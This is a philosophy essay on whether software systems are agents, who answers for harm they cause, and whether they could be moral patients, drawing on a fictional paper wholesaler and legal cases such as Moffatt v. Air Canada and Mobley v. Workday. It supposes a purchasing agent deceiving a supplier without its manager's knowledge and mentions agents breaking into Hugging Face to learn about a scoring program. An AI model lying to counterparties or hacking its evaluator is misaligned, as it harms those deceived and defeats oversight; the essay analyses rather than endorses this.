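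Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has such beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether something simpler might be enough. Davidson was stricter and held that only creatures with language have beliefs. His view would deny beliefs to a cat stalking a bird, and excluding the reordering program does not seem a good enough reason to accept that.

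### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the assumption that it has certain beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given them. He called the last of these the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs and goals if this stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and it needs no further inner ingredient.

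His reason was that people attribute beliefs to one another in the same way. A chess player concludes that her opponent wants to take her queen without examining his brain, and she can predict a chess program's moves by making the same assumption about it.

The stance is more useful for some of the wholesaler's systems than for others. Someone who assumes that the credit system wants to make money would expect it to refuse the bookbinder's order, which has an expected loss of 24.80 euros. But the version with a stored threshold accepts the order, as its design would correctly predict.

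Someone who assumes that the reordering program wants a full warehouse can correctly predict that it will place larger orders after a theft, but the formula gives their exact size. The purchasing agent has no such formula, and nobody can work out its next email from its billions of weights. Someone who assumed that it wanted to avoid an empty warehouse could still have predicted that it would buy paper elsewhere when the cheaper supplier announced a delay.

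One objection is that the verdict depends on how much the observer knows. A visitor who has never seen the reordering formula may find the intentional stance helpful, while the programmer doesn't need it. Dung follows Dennett in replying that the pattern in the behaviour is objective, whether or not anyone uses it. If so, the reordering program has a simple goal even from its programmer's point of view. Dennett accepted such results and treated the thermostat as a limiting case of something with beliefs.

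Another objection is that the system may be only a mechanism, and talk of its goals a useful fiction. *Can AI systems have free will?* argues that if such talk is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining a system, this is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. This reply is more convincing for the purchasing agent than for the reordering program, which can be explained better without referring to goals.

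### Do language-model agents have beliefs and desires?

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories. One of these holds that thinking is operating on sentences in an inner language, which *AI Wellbeing* says is English for a language agent. When the purchasing agent's text contains "The delivery will be a week late", the agent's next step depends on that sentence. Philosophers who define belief by the role that scientists find it plays in human psychology may disagree, because a language model's internal workings differ so much from a human's.

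*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from a definition close to Dennett's and proposes to test it by asking a model many questions about the same case. If the model acts as if it has a belief, one hidden number should account for most of its answers. A purchasing agent that thinks a delivery has a 30 per cent chance of being late should give roughly that figure when asked. If lateness would cost the firm 300 euros, the agent should also be willing to pay up to 90 euros extra for a delivery that is certain to be on time. If it says 30 per cent but won't pay 10 euros, crediting it with the belief doesn't help predict what it will do.

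Such a test works best when the goal is known. If a dog ignores unattended food, one can infer that it hasn't noticed the food, because one knows that dogs want food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. Suppose the purchasing agent buys at 21 euros a box when another supplier charges 18. It may believe that the cheaper supplier will be late, or it may have learned to buy from whoever comes first in the list. A single purchase can't distinguish these explanations, but the firm could rearrange the list and see whether the agent's choice changes. The problem is worse with a chatbot that only talks, since it takes no actions to compare with its words.

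The standard theory also requires beliefs to cause actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments on this in small grid worlds presented to the agents as text. The researchers estimated the agents' beliefs from their reports and internal activity, and tracked which action they preferred as they reasoned. Agents reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but changes in particular beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action. When the researchers transplanted the start of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced an immediate choice, the choice followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity during the reasoning gave them only limited control over the action.

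The transplants are good evidence that what an agent writes while reasoning influences what it does, which is part of what the standard theory requires of a reason. The loose connection between beliefs and preferences is some evidence that the agent doesn't act for reasons, but people have this problem too. A clerk may know that she should order today and still put it off, and nobody concludes from this that clerks never act for reasons. The grid worlds are also far simpler than purchasing, and the measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

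In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) require an agent to have more than beliefs and desires. Its actions must also be coherent, given its model of the world, and someone must be able to trace their causes. The traceability requirement seems to favour the wrong systems, since anyone can trace the reordering program's orders to its formula, while tracing a language model's decision through its weights is extremely hard.

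### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that determines what to do in each situation. The paper uses the example of a stone blocking a pipe to show why it isn't enough to look at what a system actually does. A stone that happens to be the right size reduces the flow of water as well as if it were trying to, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

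Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

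If the mouse heads left, its chance is 0.30. The two chances swap if q falls to 0.1, so a mouse that knows about the change will head left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was and p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually slip to the right. The mouse needs a way to learn of the change, such as trying many times.

The reordering program fails this test. Suppose the supplier starts selling paper in packs of five boxes. The program still orders half the shortage, so with 300 boxes in stock it orders 100 and receives 500 boxes. The stock then swings as it did when k was 2.5. Each order responds to the stock, but the program doesn't change its ordering rule. A manager who found out about the packs would lower k from 0.5 to 0.1, and the stock would settle at 460 again, so the manager and the program together pass the test.

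Kenton and colleagues say much the same about a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in the cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. A trained policy with fixed weights also generally fails this test, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

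This conclusion is less surprising than it may sound for the reordering program, because anything that includes the manager includes an agent, as an information system does. Training is a more interesting case because no person has to notice the change. If suppliers in the training tasks sold packs of five, training could produce a model that ordered fewer packs, even if no developer had thought about packs.

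It is hard to say whether the purchasing agent passes. Its weights are fixed, but if an email from the supplier mentions packs of five, the agent will probably order a fifth as many. Its policy has then changed if "policy" means how it orders paper, but not if "policy" means the fixed function that turns any text into a reply. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues place language models at the top of Dennett's scale of ways to adapt, partly because people can teach them things through their instructions.

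*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more technical version of this problem. Kenton and colleagues' method uses a causal diagram with one variable for each event, such as the mouse's move, and another for the rule behind the event. But they don't define what makes something a rule variable, and a modeller can express essentially the same causal model with or without such variables. The method finds an agent in one version but not the other. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes.

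*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats the causal test as a definition of functional agency, which concerns what a system does rather than what it experiences. It adds that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires that an agent itself be able to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. This excludes the thermostat without needing a diagram. Taken literally, however, the condition is easy to meet. The credit program that compares an expected 30.40 euros from accepting an order with zero from refusing it already has a very simple model of what each action would lead to.

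### The level of description

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders made the choice of description part of the definition. A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer takes into account. At a given level, an agent must meet three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
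- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without a direct response to something outside it.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders wanted a definition that covers both people and software without first settling which of them have minds. They used it to make a further claim about moral accountability.

The spreadsheet lacks autonomy because it changes only when the clerk types. The ordinary reordering program affects the stock, responds to it, and starts each night on its own, but it isn't adaptable because its rule never changes. For the version that draws a new k whenever the stock leaves the range from 100 to 900, the answer depends on the level at which the program is described. An observer who can see the stock, the orders and k may see k change from 2.5 to 0.5 because of events in the warehouse, and at this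 level the program meets all three criteria. At the level of the complete code, the program follows a single fixed rule, much as Ashby said of the homeostat, so it isn't adaptable.

Floridi and Sanders accept both verdicts, as long as each observer states the level. But people might fail to qualify as agents too. Someone who knew every physical law that governs the clerk's brain might see only fixed rules there, however much the clerk learned. Floridi answers that the purpose of a description determines which level is appropriate. That is reasonable, but it means two people with different purposes can disagree about whether a program is an agent without either being wrong.

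In later work, Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. Software can now succeed at tasks for which a person would need intelligence, and in his view it does so without having any. The purchasing agent could therefore be an agent that understands nothing about paper. This view usefully separates whether a system is an agent from whether it is intelligent, two questions that the standard theory tends to join. But the denial of intelligence needs its own argument, because people would call a clerk intelligent for working out that a late delivery will leave the warehouse empty for four days.

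In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices. They adapt conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues and try to show that each requires a choice by the observer. An agent needs a boundary, but one can count a person's stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. It must be the source of its actions, but Kenton and colleagues' test of this depends on which variables one chooses. It must have a goal, but one can say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. It must also adapt, but whether a rule that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive depends on which changes one counts.

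Abel and colleagues admit that their argument is informal, and it supports less than they claim. Some of its steps show only that certain systems allow more than one plausible description, not that all do. An example about a stick doesn't refute Barandiaran and colleagues' earlier argument that a cell makes its own boundary.

Agency also isn't a matter of taste just because it depends on a frame. A passenger's speed is zero relative to her train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive power might be a guide. If so, the broken thermostat has no goal worth mentioning, because "the output is always 20" already predicts everything it will do.

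### Learning what an action leads to

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour counts as action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Suppose a bird tries some red pellets and likes them. Its visual system has a state that occurs when a red pellet is in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. Dretske regarded the state as a simple belief that now controls what the bird does. A thermostat's behaviour doesn't count as action, because an engineer connected its temperature sensor to the heating.

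Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to produce the label "panda" in response to an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

Butlin explains this by how the systems learn. AlexNet learned from labelled pictures, a method called supervised learning. The training procedure gave it the right answer after each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situations it meets later. To do well, it must learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward, even if those actions bring no reward themselves.

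Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action. After acting, it corrects the estimate by part of the following error:

error = R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(this action)

R is the reward just received, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a purchasing program can request a price from a second supplier, for a reward of 0, and then buy from that supplier, for a reward of 3. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error.

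In the first round, asking produces no error, but buying produces an error of 3, so the estimate for buying rises to 1.5. In the second round, asking leads to buying, which now has an estimate of 1.5, so the error for asking is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and its estimate rises to about 0.68. After many rounds, the estimate for asking approaches 2.7. If accepting the first supplier's offer earns 1 immediately, a program that has tried both often enough will prefer to ask, although asking has never earned a reward. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and argues that it makes reinforcement learners agents.

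His account excludes the credit system, even if the firm updates its estimates every year. The system's refusals do affect its later data, as when it stopped learning about customers with the bookbinder's record. But the update only compares estimates with who paid, so it can't train the system to accept a risky customer now to learn about others like her. The purchasing agent qualifies if its developers rewarded the model for completing multi-step tasks. If they trained it only to predict the next word, it would be closer to AlexNet.

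Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, says that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung considers this only a stronger form of goal-directedness. A person's brain calculates how to move her hand toward a glass, but she can't reflect on those calculations, and they aren't her reasons for drinking. Dung thinks a reason must belong to the whole system in a way that such calculations do not.

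Dennett objected to Dretske's requirement of a history of learning. If evolution or a designer could produce the same connections, it isn't clear why learning should matter. An engineer could type the purchasing program's final estimates into a new machine, which would then ask the second supplier just as reliably without having learned anything. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement but admits that there is more to say in its defence.

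### Degrees or a threshold

The philosophers Symons and Abumusab argued in 2024 that sharp definitions of agency make it harder to understand how language models affect society, and that it is more realistic to study agency in dimensions and degrees. Dung developed an account of this kind with five dimensions, which the table applies to two of the wholesaler's systems.

| Dimension | What it requires | The reordering program | The purchasing agent |
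|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and restoring them after a disturbance | Some, since it restores the stock | More, since it also compares ways to keep the firm supplied |
| Autonomy | Starting activity without a prompt and relying on learning | Some, since it starts every night but learns nothing | More, since it works for a month on one instruction and relies on training |
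| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Its orders go out unchecked | Its orders and emails go out unchecked |
| Planning | Learning to take steps that pay off later | None | Up to thirty days ahead |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on reasons | None | Uncertain |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, the purchasing agent has more agency than the reordering program. But a chatbot that only answers questions may plan better than the reordering program while having less autonomy and efficacy, in which case neither has more agency overall.

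Dung's account still contains a threshold. He argues that a system with no goals also scores zero on the other dimensions, and gives the pocket calculator as an example. The spreadsheet is much like a calculator. The credit system is harder to place, because it seeks no particular state but turns people down on its own. If it scores zero for efficacy, that score is a poor measure of what it can do to the bookbinder.

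MacDermott and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, with eight dimensions that include influence, coherence and several aspects of adaptation. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, while the Go-playing program AlphaGo is more coherent than a human but has far fewer options. Three of them had worked with Kenton on the test that doesn't count a thermostat by itself as an agent, so the same researchers can get different answers depending on whether they ask if something is an agent or how much agency it has.

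van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold against Symons and Abumusab. They argue that people treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. The owner of a cat that likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there, and people rely on machines but don't trust them as they trust one another. This argument is not very strong, because people also adjust their behaviour by degrees. The wholesaler can raise its purchasing agent's budget as its record improves without ever deciding whether it is an agent.

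Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that an agent's actions must depend on its environment, its range of possible actions, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. It must also develop new goals while pursuing those it was given. They concluded that the language models of 2023 were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models learned and how. However, they thought one could argue that the simulated characters in an experiment by Park and colleagues were agents, at least within their simulated town. Each character had its own memories, which affected its plans, and its actions added to those memories.

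Newer systems come closer to this threshold. The purchasing agent keeps notes on its suppliers and uses them later. Whether it forms new goals depends on how new a goal has to be. In one of van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's examples, an octopus that has learned to hunt alongside fish may then set out to find fish, a new goal that serves its old one of catching prey. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about the scoring program acquired a goal in much the same way.

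### The accounts applied to the four systems

The last table assumes that the reordering program and the credit system follow fixed rules.

| Account | Spreadsheet | Reordering program | Credit system | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | No | Doubtful: its record and target resemble a belief and a desire, but have only one use | No | Doubtful: its written reasoning affects its actions, but its beliefs and goals are hard to identify |
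| Intentional stance | No | Doubtful: a goal predicts its behaviour, but the formula does so better | No | Yes |
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | No | No | No | Doubtful: its notes change how it buys, but its weights stay the same |
| Causal test | No | No, though it passes together with its manager | No, though it passes together with its manager | Doubtful: it adapts to news that it reads, but one can also describe its policy as fixed |
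| Learning from later rewards | No | No | No | Doubtful: the answer depends on how its developers trained the model |
| Five dimensions | None | Low | Doubtful: it affects people without help but seeks no particular state | Fairly high, but doubtful on intentionality: it is unclear whether it can reflect on its reasons |
| Individual history and new goals | No | No | No | Doubtful: it learns from its own experience, but its new goals may only serve the old one |

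## Responsibility and moral standing

Even if the wholesaler's purchasing agent counts as an agent, it does not follow that anyone may blame or sue it, or owes it moral consideration. Suppose that, without the manager's knowledge, it tells the more expensive supplier the lie about a competitor's 15-euro offer. The supplier lowers his price from 21 to 19 euros a box on an order of 80 boxes, losing 160 euros. Who should be held responsible for the loss?

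### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines do some things for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He began with ordinary machines, whose behavior the manufacturer specifies. An owner who uses such a machine as specified takes over control of it and responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In other cases nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, as when a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

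His argument has four premises:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine cannot take over the responsibility that they lose.
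4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

It follows that society will face more and more harm for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible. Matthias leaves the third premise unstated. He attributes the errors to the machine but says the gap concerns the human side of the relationship.

One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns in an office tower. An executive waits half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Mistakes are part of learning by trial and error, so a more careful programmer could not have removed them all.

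The weak point is the second premise, which treats control over each action as the only control that matters. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict errors statistically, but he seems to dismiss it too quickly, on the grounds that a statistic can't guarantee against a particular error. If the purchasing agent gets one of its 50 orders wrong each day, the manager can't tell which one, but he can expect about 250 mistakes in a year of 250 working days. He accepted those mistakes when he let the orders go out unchecked. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without an adequate warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the only one that matters to the person who suffers the loss.

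The gap is therefore narrower than he claimed, and covers only harm of a kind that nobody had good reason to expect. Even the attack on Hugging Face only partly fits that description, because a team at OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier.

Matthias also slightly misplaces the responsibility gap. People have less control over a machine when they can't foresee its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning. The purchasing agent isn't one of his clearest cases, because its weights stay fixed while it works, yet nobody can tell beforehand whether it will lie to a supplier. The credit system changes its rule if the firm updates its estimates every year, but anyone can look up the new figures.

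Someone may be responsible even when it is hard to find out who. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that complex technology makes it harder to identify the responsible person. If the supplier can't discover whether the lie came from the training, the instructions or a missing check, that practical difficulty doesn't prove that no one is responsible.

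Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but they differ in the supplier's case. An insurer could pay the supplier his 160 euros without anyone deserving blame, but it couldn't give him someone to resent. The loss of the Mars vehicle creates no need for someone to resent, because nobody was deceived.

### Could the system itself be answerable?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that a machine can be morally accountable for its actions without being responsible for them. They call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. An agent is accountable if it is the source of the good or evil. It is responsible only if praise and blame are appropriate, which depends on its intentions and understanding. For example, a rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good,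 although nobody thinks the dog considered its duties.

On this view, the purchasing agent would be accountable for the lie if it meets the criteria for being an agent. People could then respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. One practical advantage is that an engineer can correct the fault before anyone decides who is guilty.

But being "accountable" normally means having to explain one's actions to someone entitled to an explanation. A firm can repair the agent, as it can repair a van with bad brakes, and the supplier gets nothing from either repair. Floridi and Sanders identify which part of a system produced the harm, which is worth tracking, but they do not identify anyone who owes the supplier an explanation.

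The American philosopher Deborah Johnson took nearly the opposite view in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She used a version of the standard theory, in which an action begins with an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act. Computers meet much of the rest of the theory's requirements, since their internal states cause movements that affect people, but they lack the intention to act, which she connected with freedom.

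Johnson held that computers are not morally neutral, because designers build their intentions into a system and users add their own when they use it. A moral judgement should therefore cover the designer, the system and the user together. The credit system is an example. Its threshold of 7.4 per cent reflects a manager's judgement about what a default costs, and the system applies that judgement even while he is on holiday. Describing the program as neutral would hide his judgement, and blaming the program alone would excuse him.

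Johnson's account fits the purchasing agent less well, because training may have given it a tendency to lie that no developer intended. The network that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin also learned something its makers did not intend. Johnson could still answer that an unintended tendency is not a free intention, and so does not by itself make the system a moral agent.

In a 2009 article on the criteria for moral agency, Kenneth Himma defended a stricter condition, that a moral agent must be conscious. He argued that moral agents can choose freely and work out what they ought to do, and that both capacities presuppose consciousness. He added that punishment has to be unpleasant for the one who receives it. If the purchasing agent is not conscious, deleting it can prevent further lies but cannot punish it for having lied.

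Himma's argument from punishment is stronger than the one from deliberation, because it is hard to see what a penalty would amount to for something that can't mind it. The claim that deliberation needs consciousness is disputed, and someone who thinks that a language model already deliberates will not accept it as a premise. Himma's consciousness condition is also hard to apply, because no accepted test shows whether a machine is conscious.

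### The Air Canada chatbot

Courts have to decide cases before such a test exists. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a dispute about a chatbot without discussing what a chatbot is, beyond calling it an automated system.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

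Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. Accounts that attribute this theory to the airline overstate what it argued, because the phrase is Rivers's. The argument as he reports it was also broader, since Air Canada would not have been liable for information from its human staff either.

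Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Each element concerns the company, the customer or the statement. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another.

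Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have paid 979.48 at the reduced fares. Rivers awarded the difference of 650.88 dollars, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The decision still serves as an example in 2026, although a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. The tribunal also had limited evidence, because Air Canada didn't describe how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on.

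The result contrasts with *Pintarich*, where the majority asked whether an official's conclusion lay behind the computer-generated letter. Rivers had to decide whether a company had been careless, which did not require him to find that any person or machine had reached a conclusion.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that helps employers handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

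American discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held in July 2024 that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She let most of the federal claims continue.

She then had to distinguish Workday from other software vendors. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". According to Mobley, they took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

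This distinction resembles the one between the clerk's spreadsheet and the more active systems, but it depends on who supplied the criteria. Suppose the wholesaler had bought its credit program. If the wholesaler's manager chose the threshold and the method of estimating risk, the seller's position would be much like that of the spreadsheet's maker. If the signs of a bad customer came from a model the seller had trained, the seller's position would be closer to Workday's. Many products fall between the two because the customer adjusts the settings of a model that someone else trained.

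Lin mentioned artificial intelligence in distinguishing tools from agents, but her best argument doesn't depend on it. She imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, which a single fixed rule could do. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about the rule could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. The law could have created this responsibility gap without any learning machine, and Lin closed it by treating the vendor as an agent.

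The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. The court therefore does not need to ask whether software can have intentions.

The July 2024 ruling came before trial, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Whether the tools take part in decisions is still in dispute. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that the tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. In June 2026 Lin denied most of Workday's request to dismiss the newer claims under California law. The law firm Duane Morris stresses in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

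More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim under a provisional arrangement that Lin allowed in May 2025, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to dissolve the age group, partly because each employer configures the software differently. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday made hiring decisions for its customers, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Lin plans a hearing on the class action for March 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not known whether the evidence will support her distinction.

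### California's bar on blaming the machine

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The governor signed the bill that added this section, AB 316, in October 2025, as the office of its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

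The statute does not make every such defendant liable. A defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defendant may also offer evidence that other people were partly at fault.

If the deceived supplier could sue in California, the wholesaler could not defend itself by saying that the purchasing agent had lied on its own. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect a lie, which is close to Matthias's second premise. AB 316 therefore prevents a company from blaming the machine instead of itself, but a court could still find that nobody was at fault. How readily courts do so will depend on what judges think a careful company should foresee, and each publicised case of an AI agent cheating makes a company's claim of surprise less believable.

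AB 316 is compatible with the view that AI systems act autonomously, and its definition of artificial intelligence refers to a system's "level of autonomy". A legislator could believe that the purchasing agent is an agent in every sense and still vote for the bill, just as someone can believe that a dog acts on its own and still make its owner pay for a bite.

### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

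The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, the company, not its software. She sometimes blurs this distinction, as when she compares "an automated agent" with a live human one. But a court can order Workday to pay damages, which it can't do to a program.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes agency as a relationship between persons, to which both consent. One person agrees that another shall have power to affect the first person's legal relations, acting on the first person's behalf and under the first person's control (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The purchasing agent affects the wholesaler's legal relations every time it places an order, and the wholesaler can control it. But it isn't a person in law, and the text it produces when it takes on a task doesn't commit it to anything.

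Software that buys goods for a firm cannot carry the duties of a human buyer. A human buyer owes her employer loyalty, so she may not take a secret payment from a supplier. If she lies to a supplier, the supplier can sue her as well as the firm. The software has no money to lose, and in this respect the law treats it as a tool of the firm, like a telephone.

An American model law of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a valid contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The term means a program that people use to act for them, and it doesn't give the program a legal status of its own.

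Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They use the law to identify problems, such as agents that exceed their authority, and look for technical ways to prevent them. A firm keeps a human buyer within her budget partly through the threat of dismissal, but a spending limit built into the ordering tool restricts the purchasing agent whether or not the agent cares about the consequences.

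Desai and Riedl also argue that developers, who train models to avoid harmful behaviour, have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. A purchasing agent supplied by a company that also sells paper might favour that company's paper while staying within every spending limit. The law of human agents helps identify this danger, which a technical limit on spending would not prevent.

### Moral agents and moral patients

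All of these disputes are about who should answer for harm that a system causes. Whether anyone can harm the system is a separate question. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake. A newborn is a moral patient, but nobody holds her responsible for anything, so moral patients need not be moral agents.

The usual reason for thinking that a being's interests count is that it can feel pain or pleasure. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues take this route seriously but describe a second one, through what they call robust agency. A robust agent does more than pursue a goal. It has something like beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, and it may also be able to reflect on them or reason about what to do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

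1. Robust agency is enough to make a being a moral patient, even if it is not conscious.
2. Certain ways of planning, reasoning and selecting actions are enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems will soon have these features.

Long, Sebo and colleagues claim only that there is a realistic chance that the premises are true, and that this is enough to require some care. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating those systems appropriately.

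Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives the first premise a 20 per cent chance, the second a 30 per cent chance if the first is true, and the third a 50 per cent chance if both are. The chance that all three are true is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3 per cent. A driver who thought there was a 3 per cent chance that a shape on the road was a person would still brake. The comparison holds only if the first number isn't close to zero, so the argument depends mostly on the first premise.

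One reason agency might matter without feeling comes from the theory that a life goes well to the extent that one's desires come true. A man who wants his novel to survive him arguably loses something if his heirs burn it, although he will never feel the loss. If desires can matter without being felt, perhaps they can matter in a being that feels nothing at all. That is a large step, because the man was conscious and cared about his novel while he was writing it, and that caring may be why its destruction is a loss to him.

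The theory also needs a strict definition of desire, because on the loosest definitions even the reordering program has one. That desire would never be satisfied, since the program would always be 40 boxes short, but this is surely no reason to pity it.

### Companies as a test case

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with organisations in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A company can have goals and act on judgements that most of its members reject. In earlier work, he and Philip Pettit showed how voting can lead to this. Suppose the wholesaler's three directors agree to switch suppliers if and only if the new one is both cheaper and reliable.

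| Director | Is the new supplier cheaper? | Is it reliable? | Should the firm switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and follows the result, the firm switches, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Counting the directors' opinions about the switch therefore can't predict what the firm will do. List considers organisations with such procedures to be agents in their own right, not just figuratively.

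Companies are a problem for the argument that robust agency is enough for moral standing. They hold views, plan years ahead, revise their strategies and sometimes adopt codes of ethics. If that were enough, dissolving a company would wrong the company itself, apart from any harm to its staff, owners and customers. Hardly anyone believes this, so it seems that something can be a sophisticated agent without having any welfare.

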